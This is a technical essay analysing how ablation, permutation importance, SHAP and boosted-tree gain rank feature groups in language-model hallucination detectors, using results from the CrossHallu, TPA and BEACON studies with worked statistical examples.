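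Removing both hidden states and attention leaves only probabilities and lowers the score by 11.5 points, to 66.1. Removing only hidden states lowers it by 0.7 points, and removing only attention lowers it by 2.1. Adding these single drops gives 2.8 points, which understates the effect of removing both groups.

Alansari and colleagues also report F1, which shows none of this. All seven Phi4-mini detectors have an F1 of 86.8 or 86.9 because they flag every answer or nearly every answer at a cut-off of 0.5. The removal drops in F1 would be 0.0, 0.1 and 0.1.

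### How much a test set of 193 answers can settle

The useless F1 scores still show how many of the test answers are hallucinations. A detector that flags every answer has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the share of answers that are hallucinated. For an F1 of 86.80 on 193 answers, 148 must be hallucinated and 45 must not be.

These counts are enough to estimate the error in an AUROC. Hanley and McNeil's standard approximation, from 1982, is

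$$SE^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_0-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}$$

Here $A$ is the AUROC, $n_1$ the number of hallucinated answers and $n_0$ the number of sound ones. $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ approximates the probability that two random hallucinated answers both score above one random sound answer, and $Q_0 = 2A^2/(1+A)$ approximates the probability that one random hallucinated answer scores above two random sound ones. For the full Phi4-mini detector, $A$ is 0.776, $Q_1$ is 0.634 and $Q_0$ is 0.678. The numerator is 0.174 + 4.676 + 3.342 = 8.19, the denominator is 148 × 45 = 6,660, and the standard error is 0.035, or 3.5 points. A 95% interval runs from about 71 to 84. Every AUROC in the Phi4-mini column falls inside it except those for attention alone and probabilities alone.

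That overstates the doubt about removal drops, because both detectors are tested on the same answers. If the test set happens to contain easy questions, both scores rise, and much of the luck cancels in the difference. With standard errors $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation $r$ between the two errors,

$$SE_{\text{drop}}^2 = s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2 r s_1 s_2$$

For the probability group, $s_1$ is 3.5 and $s_2$ is 3.9. The standard error of the 5.0-point drop is then 5.2 points if the errors are uncorrelated, 3.7 at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.7 at 0.9. The drop is more than twice its standard error only if the correlation is about 0.8 or higher. A correlation that high is plausible for two detectors that share most of their inputs, but estimating it requires the scores of the individual answers, not just the published averages. The 0.7-point drop for hidden states can't be distinguished from zero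 even at a correlation of 0.95, where its standard error is 1.1 points.

Phi4-mini's hidden states work well alone, at about six standard errors above chance, and their removal drop is probably small. It is unclear whether attention's drop of 2.1 is really larger than 0.7.

The "±" that the paper gives for each score is the standard deviation over six random seeds, which is 1.1 points for the full Phi4-mini detector. A new seed changes the network's starting weights but not the test questions. The significance tests also reflect only variation between seeds, because they compare the full detector with each smaller one over the six matched runs. In the 18 cases where training and test data come from the same dataset, removing hidden states makes a difference at p < 0.05 in 10, removing probabilities in 10 and removing attention in 8. Such a result is evidence that the difference would persist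 if the detectors were retrained, but not that it would persist on another 193 questions.

The HalluScore results need even more caution. The F1 of the detectors that flag every answer implies that only 9 of Phi4-mini's 206 test answers are free of hallucination. The full detector for Phi4-mini has an AUROC of 57.0, with a standard error of about 9 points. Removing the attention features raises the AUROC to 67.0, but that gain could easily be luck.

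### Qwen2.5: a group that does damage

Qwen2.5's detector on HalluScore reverses the Phi4-mini pattern. Attention is the best single group, at 70.3, but removing hidden states causes the largest drop, 11.8 points, compared with 5.0 for attention. Removing probabilities improves the detector by 1.3 points. The Shapley values are 13.5 for hidden states, 11.4 for attention and 1.4 for probabilities.

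Removing hidden states lowers the score by 11.8 points, to 64.4, and leaves a detector with attention and probability features. Attention alone scores 70.3, so half of the drop comes from keeping the probability features after hidden states are gone. Someone who could no longer use hidden states would discard the probability features as well.

One can instead compare the best detector available with and without each group. The best of all seven is hidden states plus attention, at 77.5. Without hidden states the best is attention alone, 7.2 points lower. Without attention the best is hidden states plus probabilities, 6.3 points lower. The wide gap between 11.8 and 5.0 shrinks to less than a point, well within the noise. (Picking the best of several detectors by their test scores flatters the winner a little, and a developer should pick on separate validation data.)

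Attention and probabilities also have the most negative interaction term here, −12.5, although they had the mildest for Phi4-mini. Redundancy can't explain all of it, because if the probability features only repeated information in the attention features, an ideal classifier would ignore them and stay at 70.3, making the term −6.6. The remaining 5.9 points come from imperfect training, most likely overfitting, since the network trains on only 621 answers. The two-signal example left out this effect, but a real ablation table combines it with all the others.

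### Silma: removal lifts the score by 32 points

In the last column of the table, the detector was trained on Silma's answers to English questions and tested on Silma's answers to the Arabic translations. It scores 43.3 with all three feature groups, which is worse than chance, and 75.3 without hidden states.

This difference is far too large to be noise. Silma's test set has 125 hallucinated and 68 sound answers, so 32 points would be nearly six standard errors even if the two detectors' errors were unrelated. The improved detector also comes within 4 points of the 78.9 scored by the detector trained directly on Arabic answers.

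A detector trained in English using only Silma's hidden states scores 32.4 in Arabic, well below chance, whereas a useless feature group would score near chance. Reversing its ranking would give 67.6, so the hidden states do separate hallucinated from sound answers in Arabic, but in the opposite direction to the one the detector learned in English. In tests within a single language, their scores are respectable, at 67.9 in English and 75.8 in Arabic. Alansari and colleagues rescale the features separately in each language, which corrects for values that are generally higher or lower in Arabic but not for a relation that changes direction. They also note that, of the six models, Silma's hidden states differ most between the languages in how they change from layer to layer, and they regard this as the reason for its erratic transfer.

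A developer who measured the removal drop only in English would have had no warning of the problem in Arabic. In English, Silma's detector scores 70.0 with all feature groups and 70.7 without hidden states, so the developer could reasonably have judged hidden states harmless, kept them, and then deployed the detector on Arabic.

By contrast, Phi4-mini's English-trained detector scores 78.0 on Arabic, slightly higher than its Arabic-trained detector, and loses 0.2 points without hidden states. Across all six models and both directions of transfer, removing hidden states raises AUROC by 3.2 points on average, but Silma accounts for the entire increase. For the other five models, removing them lowers AUROC by 1.7 points on average.

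### Shuffling the same detectors

Alansari and colleagues also measured each group's permutation importance in the full detectors, as the average loss in AUROC over 20 shuffles. They conclude that the detectors rely overwhelmingly on hidden states when training and test data come from the same dataset, and say this agrees with the ablation results.

Their bar chart shows these importances for each model, averaged over the three datasets. Averaging the subset scores the same way gives the following standalone gains and removal drops in AUROC points.

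| Model | Alone: hidden states | Alone: attention | Alone: probabilities | Drop: hidden states | Drop: attention | Drop: probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allam | 13.7 | 9.3 | 12.1 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Silma | 16.8 | 14.3 | 16.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| Phi4-mini | 18.3 | 7.0 | 11.6 | 2.4 | −2.2 | 5.9 |
| Ministral | 20.1 | 10.4 | 6.9 | 8.4 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.9 | 19.3 | 6.1 | 5.7 | 3.7 | −1.0 |
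| Aya | 24.4 | 11.6 | 19.1 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 9.0 |

The claim that shuffling mirrors the ablation holds for the results with each group alone, but not for the removal drops. Alone, hidden states are the best group for every model except Qwen2.5. Removing them causes the largest drop only for Allam, Ministral and Qwen2.5, while removing probabilities causes the largest drop for Silma, Phi4-mini and Aya. Averaged over all six models, the drops are 3.7 points for hidden states and 3.4 for probabilities, which is too close to show that the detector relies overwhelmingly on one group. In the 18 cases behind the averages, removing probabilities causes the largest drop in 11, hidden states in 5 and attention in 2.

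The disagreement matters most for the probability features. Alansari and colleagues write that removing them generally changes performance little, and suspect that they are redundant or noisy. Shuffling them may well have little effect, but when Aya's detector on HalluScore is retrained without them, its score falls from 79.8 to 61.1. The size of this drop is very uncertain because only 12 of the test answers are sound, but 18.7 points is about two standard errors even if the errors in the two scores are unrelated.

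For transfer between languages, CrossHallu reports that all three feature groups have small and similar permutation importances, and infers that no single group carries a strong signal between languages. The subset scores contradict this for at least two models. When trained on English and tested on Arabic, attention features alone score 70.7 for Silma and 73.6 for Phi4-mini. Permutation importance is poorly suited to finding this signal for Silma because the full detector already scores below chance, so shuffling its attention features has little room to lower the score.

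### Why shuffling and retraining disagree

Compensation is the simpler of two reasons: only a retrained detector can rely more on the groups that remain. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, work out how much this matters for a linear regression scored by squared error. Shuffling feature $j$ costs, on average,

$$2\beta_j^2 \sum_i (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j)^2$$

where $\beta_j$ is the feature's weight and $\bar{x}_j$ its mean. Dropping the feature and refitting the model costs approximately

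$$\beta_j^2 \sum_i \delta_{ij}^2$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is the part of the feature that the other features cannot predict.

If the features are independent, $\delta_{ij}$ is the feature's whole distance from its mean, and shuffling the feature raises the loss twice as much as dropping it, because shuffling removes the correct value and also adds a wrong one. If another feature has a correlation of 0.9 with this one, only 19% of this feature's variance is unpredictable, so dropping it raises the loss only 19% as much as before. The increase from shuffling stays the same, provided the weight does too, and is now more than ten times the increase from dropping.

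The other reason is extrapolation, which affects flexible models such as neural networks and random forests. Shuffling creates impossible combinations of feature values, and these models still have to return predictions for them, even though nothing in their training determined what those predictions should be.

To see how this affects importance rankings, Hooker and Mentch simulated data with known feature weights. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The weights were 1 for features 1 to 5, 0 for feature 6, and 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5 for features 7 to 10. All ten features varied between 0 and 1. Features 1 and 2 were correlated, and the rest were independent. The researchers fitted random forests, neural networks with 20 hidden units, and linear regressions to 2,000 observations at a time, and ranked the features by permutation importance.

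When the correlation was zero, all three kinds of model ranked the features by their weights. At a correlation of 0.9, the linear regressions still did so, but the forests and the neural networks ranked features 1 and 2 above features 3, 4 and 5, which had the same weight, and often above feature 9, which had a larger weight. In a variant where features 1 and 2 had a weight of 0.8 and should have ranked lower, more data removed the error when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

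A smaller simulation shows where the error comes from. The outcome depended only on feature 1, and feature 2 was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with feature 1. The training points lay along a diagonal band, where the forests correctly learned that only feature 1 matters. Shuffling spread the test points over the whole square, including corners with no training points. In those corners, a tree can only average over training points from one end of the band or the other, so its prediction also changes with feature 2. Feature 2 therefore received importance despite being irrelevant. Neural networks failed differently, because networks trained on the same kind of data agreed with each other inside the band but diverged outside it, and these erratic predictions also inflate the measured loss.

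Hooker and Mentch then tried four alternatives that avoid testing the model on data unlike its training data. They dropped the feature and retrained, shuffled it and retrained, replaced it with values drawn to fit the other features, and replaced it with such values and retrained. All four produced about the same ranking, and all four gave features 1 and 2 less importance as the correlation between them rose. This is also a distortion if the goal is to recover the weights, since both features still have a weight of 1. For such cases, Hooker and Mentch advise removing pairs of features jointly and retraining, because measuring features one at a time cannot show a pair's joint importance. The subset scores of Alansari and colleagues include these joint removals.

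The choice of method also changes rankings on real data. Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature looked important when they shuffled its values in a trained random forest, but quite unimportant when they retrained the forest after shuffling. A researcher who chose features by the first ranking might have picked temperature over the year of the rental, although the second ranking favours the year.

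For the hallucination detectors, compensation certainly plays a part, since the retrained Phi4-mini detector recovers all but 0.7 points without hidden states. Extrapolation probably does too, because the detector is a neural network and shuffling the hidden-state group pairs the layer-to-layer changes of one answer with the attention changes of another. How often this creates combinations unlike any real answer depends on how closely the two groups move together, which can't be determined from the published scores. Shuffling the hidden-state features in the training data as well and then retraining would settle whether extrapolation matters. The detector would keep the same number of inputs, which removes the overfitting effect seen with Qwen2.5, and its training data would include the kinds of combinations it is tested on.

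Whatever causes the gap, permutation importance is useful for predicting how much worse a deployed detector would perform if a software fault scrambled its hidden-state features.

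## TPA: SHAP plots and source removal on the same detector

*TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applied both SHAP and feature removal to one hallucination detector. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and the ACL conference version followed in July 2026.

The detector looks for hallucinations in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up documents and passes them to the language model with the user's question. An answer counts as hallucinated if any part of it is inconsistent with the documents, which the study assumes are relevant and correct. Earlier work attributed such errors to a conflict between the documents and the knowledge in the model's feed-forward networks (FFNs), the parts of each layer that process one token's vector at a time. Lu and colleagues suspected that other components matter too, so they built features that cover all of them.

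### Seven sources for every token

The hidden state is a running vector: every layer adds the output of its attention heads to it, and then the output of its FFN. After the last layer, a step called the final LayerNorm rescales the vector before the model computes the token probabilities. TPA, short for "next token probability attribution", reads a probability off the running vector at each stage along the way:

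$$\Phi(h, y) = [\mathrm{Softmax}(h W_U)]_y$$

Here $h$ is the running vector, $W_U$ is the matrix the model uses at the end to score all tokens, and $y$ is the token it generated. A component's contribution is the change in $\Phi$ from just before it to just after it. If $\Phi$ rises from 0.30 to 0.45 across a layer's attention heads and then falls to 0.40 across its FFN, attention gets +0.15 and the FFN gets −0.05. The contribution of the initial embedding, the vector before the first layer, is the first value of $\Phi$. The contribution of the final LayerNorm is the model's actual probability minus the last value of $\Phi$.

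TPA then divides each layer's attention contribution among the heads, and each head's share among the places it attended to: the user's query, the documents, the earlier tokens of the answer, and the most recent token ("self"). If a head's share is 0.10 and 60% of its attention is on the documents, the documents receive 0.06. The division among heads is partly a convention. Each head's share is proportional to the exponential of its effect on the token's score. Exponentials are always positive, so a head that lowered the token's score still gets positive credit when the layer's attention as a whole made the token more likely. Lu and colleagues chose this rule because dividing in direct proportion to the effects is unstable when they sum to nearly zero.

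All the intermediate readings cancel, so the seven contributions sum exactly to the token's probability:

$$P(y) = \Delta_{\text{query}} + \Delta_{\text{documents}} + \Delta_{\text{past}} + \Delta_{\text{self}} + \Delta_{\text{FFN}} + \Delta_{\text{LayerNorm}} + \Delta_{\text{initial}}$$

A large FFN contribution is normal for "the" or "of" but suspicious for a name. TPA therefore labels every word with one of 18 parts of speech and averages the seven contributions for each part of speech, which gives 7 × 18 = 126 features. For example, LN_NUM is the LayerNorm's average contribution to numerals, and RAG_NOUN is the documents' average contribution to nouns. If a part of speech doesn't appear in an answer, its seven features are zero.

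The detector uses five XGBoost classifiers, which vote on each answer. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it, and adds up their outputs. Lu and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds.

### What removing a source costs

The removal study uses RAGTruth, where the full detector has an F1 of 0.724 on answers by Llama-2-7B, 0.798 on Llama-2-13B, 0.784 on Llama-3-8B and 0.870 on Mistral-7B. Lu and colleagues removed one source at a time, with all 18 of its features. Removing the documents or the FFN consistently lowered F1. The paper gives a 3.01% drop on Llama-2-7B as an example but does not specify which removal caused it. Removing the final LayerNorm lowered F1 by 5.83% on Llama-3-8B. Removing the self token raised F1 slightly on Mistral-7B, but Lu and colleagues kept that source so that all models would have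 the same features.

It is unclear whether these percentages are points on the F1 scale, which would put Llama-3-8B at 0.726, or relative changes, which would put it at 0.739. Lu and colleagues also don't state whether they retrained the classifiers after each removal, though retraining is the natural reading of an ablation. If they filled the empty slots with zeros instead, the detector would have treated each answer as having no words of the kinds those slots represent.

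Across the five seeds, the full detector's F1 has a standard deviation of 0.4 points on Llama-2-7B and 0.5 on Llama-3-8B, so drops of 3 and 5.8 points are unlikely to come from random variation in training. The choice of test answers matters more, as it did for CrossHallu. In a test set of 450 answers, half of them hallucinated, an F1 of 0.72 with the recall of the Llama-2-7B detector would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a 3-point drop could partly be due to which answers were sampled, even if both detectors are tested on the same ones.

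The Llama-3-8B result has another weakness. That part of RAGTruth has no separate training set, so Lu and colleagues used cross-validation after tuning the classifier's settings on the available data. If the smaller detectors kept settings tuned for the full detector, the drops are somewhat too large.

Removing the documents and the FFN one at a time shows that each source adds something to the other six. Lu and colleagues regard the resulting drops as confirming the importance of the conflict between the two sources, but single removals can't show that, because the drops could also occur if the sources contributed separately. Testing for a conflict would require at least a detector with both sources removed, and then some way to distinguish interaction from dependence.

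### What the SHAP plots show

Lu and colleagues plotted the ten features with the largest SHAP values for each language model. RAG_NOUN dominates for both Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B. RAG_ADP, the documents' contribution to adpositions such as "in" and "of", ranks first for Llama-3-8B. QUERY_NOUN is among the top features for Mistral-7B, and LN_NUM is prominent for Llama-2-7B. High values of LN_NUM push the prediction towards "hallucinated" on Llama-2-7B but towards "sound" on Llama-2-13B.

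SHAP and removal both indicate that the documents matter and that sources other than the documents and FFN also contribute. For the LayerNorm, though, the SHAP finding about numerals is for Llama-2-7B, while the 5.83% drop from removal is for Llama-3-8B.

On Llama-3-8B, the top SHAP feature, RAG_ADP, belongs to the documents, but Lu and colleagues single out the removal of the LayerNorm features. These results are compatible because RAG_ADP is only one of 18 document features, while the removal study took out all 18 LayerNorm features together. The other six sources may also make up for much of what is lost when the document features are removed.

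The removal study cannot show the reversal of LN_NUM, because the loss from removing a feature does not depend on whether high values raise or lower the predicted risk of hallucination. Lu and colleagues suggest that larger models may use the LayerNorm differently, but the reversal could also arise because absent words are scored as zero. Suppose that answers with numbers are hallucinated more often, and that the classifier uses LN_NUM mainly to detect whether an answer contains any. If the LayerNorm usually adds probability to numerals, answers with numbers score above zero, so high values look risky. If it usually subtracts probability, they score below zero, so high values look safe. The direction would then reverse although the link between numbers and hallucination stayed the same. Redrawing the plots for only the answers that contain numerals would test this. Removing the LayerNorm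 would not reveal it, because the other six numeral features are also zero when there are no numbers.

### How SHAP divides a tree's output

Lu and colleagues don't report which version of Tree SHAP they used or the units of the SHAP values. Both can affect the ranking, as one small tree shows.

Suppose the tree was trained on 100 answers. It first checks whether the documents contributed little to the nouns. For 60 answers they contributed more, and the tree outputs −1 in log-odds. For the other 40, it checks whether the LayerNorm contributed a lot to the numerals. It outputs +2 for the 30 answers where it did and 0 for the 10 where it didn't. The LayerNorm contribution was also high for 10 of the first 60 answers, but the tree doesn't check it there. The average output over all 100 answers is 0.

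For an answer with both warning signs, the tree outputs +2. If only the LayerNorm feature is known, the first split is undetermined, so Tree SHAP averages the two branches: 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2. If only the noun feature is known, the answer goes to the second split, and the two main versions of Tree SHAP handle that split differently.

The path-dependent version weights the branches by the training answers that reached this split. Of those 40 answers, 30 had a high LayerNorm contribution, so the expected output is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. The interventional version simplifies by ignoring the known feature when weighting the branches. With all 100 answers as the background, 40 have a high LayerNorm contribution, so the expected output is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Averaging over the two feature orders gives the SHAP values. The last row of the table uses the true conditional averages.

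| Version | Output knowing only the noun feature | Output knowing only the LayerNorm feature | SHAP value, noun feature | SHAP value, LayerNorm feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.65 | 0.35 |
| Interventional | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| True conditional | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.125 | 0.875 |

The noun feature gets nearly five times as much credit as the LayerNorm feature in the path-dependent version, but less than twice as much in the interventional one. The path-dependent version uses correlations only in the order in which the tree splits, although it looks like an approximation of the conditional version. Here it accounts for how common high LayerNorm contributions are among answers with weak document support, but not for how common weak document support is among answers with high LayerNorm contributions. Its values are farther from the conditional values than the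 interventional ones are.

XGBoost adds the outputs of its trees, so a feature's SHAP value for the whole model is the sum of its SHAP values for the individual trees, and the software can calculate these one tree at a time. The path-dependent version goes through each tree once and tracks the share of feature subsets that would reach each leaf, so it doesn't need to try every subset of the 126 features.

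In the copied-signal example, one of two identical features got all the credit in a single tree. Credit should be split less arbitrarily in TPA's ensemble, because each tree is trained on a random 70% to 90% of the features. A tree that lacks one of two overlapping features can split on the other, so the two tend to share the credit.

These sums are in log-odds. SHAP can also divide up the predicted probability, which changes the relative size of the credits. An increase from 3 to 5 in log-odds raises the probability only from 0.95 to 0.99. An increase from −0.5 to 0.5 is half as large in log-odds but raises the probability from 0.38 to 0.62. A feature that mostly makes confident predictions more confident can therefore rank high in log-odds and low in probability. Such a feature would also do little for F1, which changes only when a prediction crosses the cut-off.

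Voting is another reason SHAP and F1 describe different things. TPA's F1 is computed on the majority vote of five classifiers. Averaging the classifiers' SHAP values would explain their average log-odds, which can be positive even if three of the five vote "sound".

### Interaction values and their even split

A SHAP value combines what a feature does by itself with its part in joint effects. SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced for tree ensembles, separate these. For features $i$ and $j$ out of $n$,

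$$\Phi_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{2\,(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v_x(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v_x(S \cup \{i\}) - v_x(S \cup \{j\}) + v_x(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the part of the output that appears only when both features are known. The 2 in the denominator splits it equally between $i$ and $j$.

In the example tree, with the interventional outputs, the bracket is 2 − 0.8 − 0.2 + 0 = 1, so each feature gets half of it, 0.5. Subtracting this from the SHAP values leaves 0.8 for the noun feature and 0.2 for the LayerNorm feature on their own. The method always splits the joint effect equally, so the split is not evidence that the two features contribute equally to it.

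The path-dependent outputs give a bracket of 0.3 for the same tree and answer. The path-dependent version can also produce a non-zero interaction value when two features are correlated but the tree just adds their effects, whereas the interventional version gives zero.

Lu and colleagues don't report interaction values, which would test their claim about the documents and the FFN better than the summary plots do. Taking one feature from each source gives 18 × 18 = 324 pairs. Large interventional interaction values among these pairs would show that the effect of the FFN's contribution on the classifier's output depends on the documents' contribution.

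### From 18 features to one source

To compare SHAP with the removal study, a reader needs one number for each source. SHAP gives 18 of them per answer, and there is no neutral way to combine them. Take these invented SHAP values for one answer:

- The documents have nine features at +0.05 and nine at −0.05.
- The FFN has 18 features at +0.03.
- The LayerNorm has one feature at +0.40 and 17 at zero.

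| Source | Sum of signed values | Sum of absolute values | Largest single value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 0 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| FFN | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| LayerNorm | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A different source ranks first in each column. The signed sum is the source's net contribution to this prediction. It is zero for the documents because their features' contributions cancel, although the classifier uses all 18 features. The sum of absolute values counts every contribution, including those that cancel. A top-ten plot for this answer would show the LayerNorm feature followed by nine document features, and would leave out the FFN even though it has the largest net contribution.

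Summing absolute values also favours groups with many features. A useless feature rarely has a SHAP value of exactly zero, because the trees fit some noise, and these small values accumulate. If each useless feature averages 0.02, a group of 18 gets 0.36 for nothing. TPA's sources all have 18 features, so the comparison between them is fairly even. But anyone who combined the four attention sources into one group and compared it with the FFN would be comparing 72 features with 18. (A claim about a set of layers, such as the one that Chen and colleagues make about the middle layers, faces the same choice whenever several features describe those layers.)

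A reasonable compromise is to add a source's signed SHAP values within each answer, take the absolute value of the total, and then average over answers. Positive and negative values within an answer can cancel, as they do in the prediction, but if a source raises the score of one answer and lowers that of another, both effects count toward its importance.

This total still differs from the SHAP value that the source would get as a single player. Suppose an effect appears only when two document features and one LayerNorm feature are all known. If each feature is a separate player, each gets a third of the effect, so the document features total two thirds. If the two document features form one player, that player and the LayerNorm feature each get half. A removal study also treats the source as one unit, so the single-player value matches it more closely.

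### A sum that needs all seven sources

Because averaging preserves sums, the seven features for each part of speech add up to the average probability of the answer's words with that part of speech. The full set of features therefore contains 18 average probabilities that aren't features themselves. Lu and colleagues consider this an advantage because low probability is a known sign of hallucination, and the detector gets this information without extra features.

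However, it complicates the removal study, because the exact sum is available only when all seven sources are present. When any source is removed, the detector can therefore lose both that source's own information and some of the information in the sum, so the same lost probability can count towards several removal drops.

An invented example with two sources shows the effect. The four rows are equally common, and an answer is hallucinated when its numerals have low probability.

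| FFN | LayerNorm | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | sound |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | sound |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | hallucinated |
| 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.4 | hallucinated |

A classifier can be right every time with both sources, 75% of the time with only the LayerNorm, and 50% of the time, which is chance, with only the FFN. Removing the LayerNorm therefore lowers accuracy by 0.50, and removing the FFN lowers it by 0.25. These drops sum to 0.75, but the total gain over chance is only 0.50. The FFN alone does not help predict hallucination, so its entire drop comes from using it together with the LayerNorm.

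We don't know whether this happens in TPA, because the remaining features may approximate the sum well. If the initial embedding contributes almost the same small amount to every token, the other six sources are enough to reconstruct the probability. XGBoost also splits on one feature at a time, so even the full detector only approximates a rule based on the sum. The effect should be largest for sources whose contributions vary a lot and are hard to predict from the others.

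The LayerNorm could be such a source. Its contribution is the model's actual probability minus a reading from the vector before rescaling. If that reading is usually close to zero, the LayerNorm features are nearly the same as the token probabilities, and the 5.83% drop on Llama-3-8B would mostly come from losing the model's confidence. Checking this by correlating the LayerNorm features with the average probabilities would take minutes.

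A fuller test is to add the 18 average probabilities to the detector as an eighth group and repeat the removals with retraining. If the drops shrink, the original drops included the loss of the sum. If they stay about the same, either the detector was already reconstructing the probabilities from the remaining sources or it hardly used them. Training a detector on the 18 probabilities alone would help distinguish these two explanations.

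### Sorting by part of speech

Lu and colleagues also compared the 126 features with versions that ignore parts of speech. One of these, TPA-Mean, averages each source's contribution over all the words. F1 is higher with parts of speech in all seven comparisons. Dolly, a second dataset, has 100 answers.

| Dataset and language model | By part of speech | Pooled average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
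| RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B | 0.7238 | 0.7055 | 0.0183 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-13B | 0.7975 | 0.7513 | 0.0462 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-3-8B | 0.7843 | 0.7458 | 0.0385 |
| RAGTruth, Mistral-7B | 0.8702 | 0.8490 | 0.0212 |
| Dolly, Llama-2-7B | 0.7527 | 0.6769 | 0.0758 |
| Dolly, Llama-2-13B | 0.8075 | 0.5828 | 0.2247 |
| Dolly, Llama-3-8B | 0.7529 | 0.5947 | 0.1582 |

Another pooled version, TPA-Stat, closes part of the gap on RAGTruth and reaches 0.7541 on Llama-3-8B. The gaps on Dolly are much larger, but they call for caution. Lu and colleagues left Dolly out of the removal study because its small size makes detailed feature comparisons unstable.

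The comparison does not show that the features interact. Suppose the risk of hallucination falls steadily as the documents contribute more to the nouns, and does not depend on their contribution to other words. A linear model with separate features can give the nouns a large weight and the other words none. The pooled average mixes the two, so a model that uses it does worse, even though no feature's effect depends on another feature.

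This example has an interaction at the level of single words, because the same document contribution matters for a noun but not for an "of". That is closer to what Lu and colleagues claim, and the F1 scores are some evidence for it. But unlike the seven pooled averages, the 126 features also show which kinds of words an answer contains, because the kinds that are absent get zeros. An answer with no numerals may have fewer opportunities to get something wrong.

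To separate the two explanations, one could shuffle the part-of-speech labels among the words of each answer, recalculate the features and retrain the detector. Each answer would keep the same number of nouns and numerals, and the detector would still have 126 features, but the labels would no longer match the words. If F1 stayed near 0.784 on Llama-3-8B, the benefit would come from knowing which kinds of words were present. If it fell back to about 0.746, the benefit would come from the match between source and part of speech.

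## BEACON and PCIB: rankings among overlapping signals

XGBoost, which TPA uses for its classifiers, computes a feature importance measure called gain as part of training. *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) uses gain to rank the 31 features of a hallucination detector. Several of these features measure nearly the same thing, so the ranking is hard to interpret.

BEACON sends a language model nearly 30 requests for each question, most of them for random samples of its answer. If the model has learned the answer, the samples should agree. Three features express disagreement as an entropy, which is zero when all samples mean the same thing and grows as they spread over more meanings. NLI semantic entropy puts two samples in the same cluster if a natural language inference (NLI) model classifies each as implying the other. A second version uses 20 samples instead of five. Bera and colleagues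 give no formula for cluster entropy, which presumably groups samples by the similarity of their embeddings. Cluster entropy ranks first with 11.6% of the gain, followed by the 20-sample entropy with 11.5% and NLI semantic entropy with 7.1%.

The data are 7,617 answers by Mistral-7B to questions from seven benchmarks, and 61.2% of the answers are hallucinated. The detector uses LightGBM, a boosted-tree program similar to XGBoost, and its AUROC averages 0.8123 over five random seeds. The ranking comes from an XGBoost version of the same detector.

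### How boosted trees compute gain

For an answer to which the trees built so far give probability $p$, and whose label is $y$ (1 for a hallucination, 0 otherwise), the usual loss has slope $g = p - y$ and curvature $h = p(1-p)$. Let $G$ and $H$ be the sums of $g$ and $h$ over the answers in a branch, and let the branch's score be $q = G^2/(H+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ penalizes large outputs. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, show that splitting the branch into a left part and a right part lowers the training loss by approximately

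$$\text{gain} = \frac{q_{\text{left}} + q_{\text{right}} - q_{\text{branch}}}{2} - \gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed charge for the extra leaf. The software compares the possible splits and keeps the one with the largest gain.

Suppose there are 100 answers, half of them hallucinated, and each starts with a prediction of 0.5. A split on entropy puts 40 hallucinated and 10 sound answers on the high side, and 10 hallucinated and 40 sound answers on the low side. Then $G$ is −15 on the high side, +15 on the low side and 0 overall; $H$ is 12.5 on each side. With both penalties at zero, the gain is ½ × (225/12.5 + 225/12.5) = 18.

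XGBoost's interfaces differ in how they combine the gains of a feature's splits into an importance score. In R, "Gain" is the feature's share of the total gain, according to XGBoost's *Feature importance* page. In the *Python API Reference*, "gain" is the average per split and "total_gain" is the sum. A feature with one split of gain 18 ranks above a feature with 50 splits of gain 2 each by average gain, but below it by total gain (18 versus 100). Bera and colleagues don't specify which measure they used.

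Unlike SHAP, gain depends on labels, but only on those of the training answers. A split that only fits noise in the training data also adds some gain.

### How overlapping features divide the gain

If we add an exact copy of the entropy feature to the example, the first tree splits on whichever of the two the software happens to pick. If that tree applies its correction in full, the predicted probability on the high side moves to 0.77, close to the true 0.80. Splitting on the other feature in the next tree would then gain only 0.28, so the feature picked first gets nearly all the credit.

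Each tree usually applies only a fraction of its correction. If it applies a tenth, the high side moves only to 0.53, and the same split is still worth 14.6 in the next tree. Later trees therefore use the same information repeatedly, and each time the software can split on either copy. BEACON's LightGBM classifier gives each tree a random 78% of the features, so, as in TPA's ensemble, some trees have only one copy available. If the software always used the first copy when both were available, the first would get about four fifths of the splits and the second about one fifth.

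XGBoost's introductory guide explains that random forests divide importance between correlated features, whereas boosting tends to concentrate it on one, but adds that "reality is not always that simple". Boosting implementations also differ. According to an answer in *Collinearity and Gradient Boosted Machines*, on a scikit-learn course forum, ordinary gradient boosting should give two collinear features half the importance each, while the histogram-based version should give it all to the first one explored.

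BEACON's entropies are not exact copies, so each probably wins the splits where it is slightly better. The 0.1-point lead of cluster entropy over the 20-sample entropy therefore means very little. Their combined share with NLI semantic entropy, 30.2%, is more informative, because moving credit among the three does not change a share of total gain. (If the percentages are averages per split, even this sum is hard to interpret.)

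### An AUROC of 0.28 is not a weak signal

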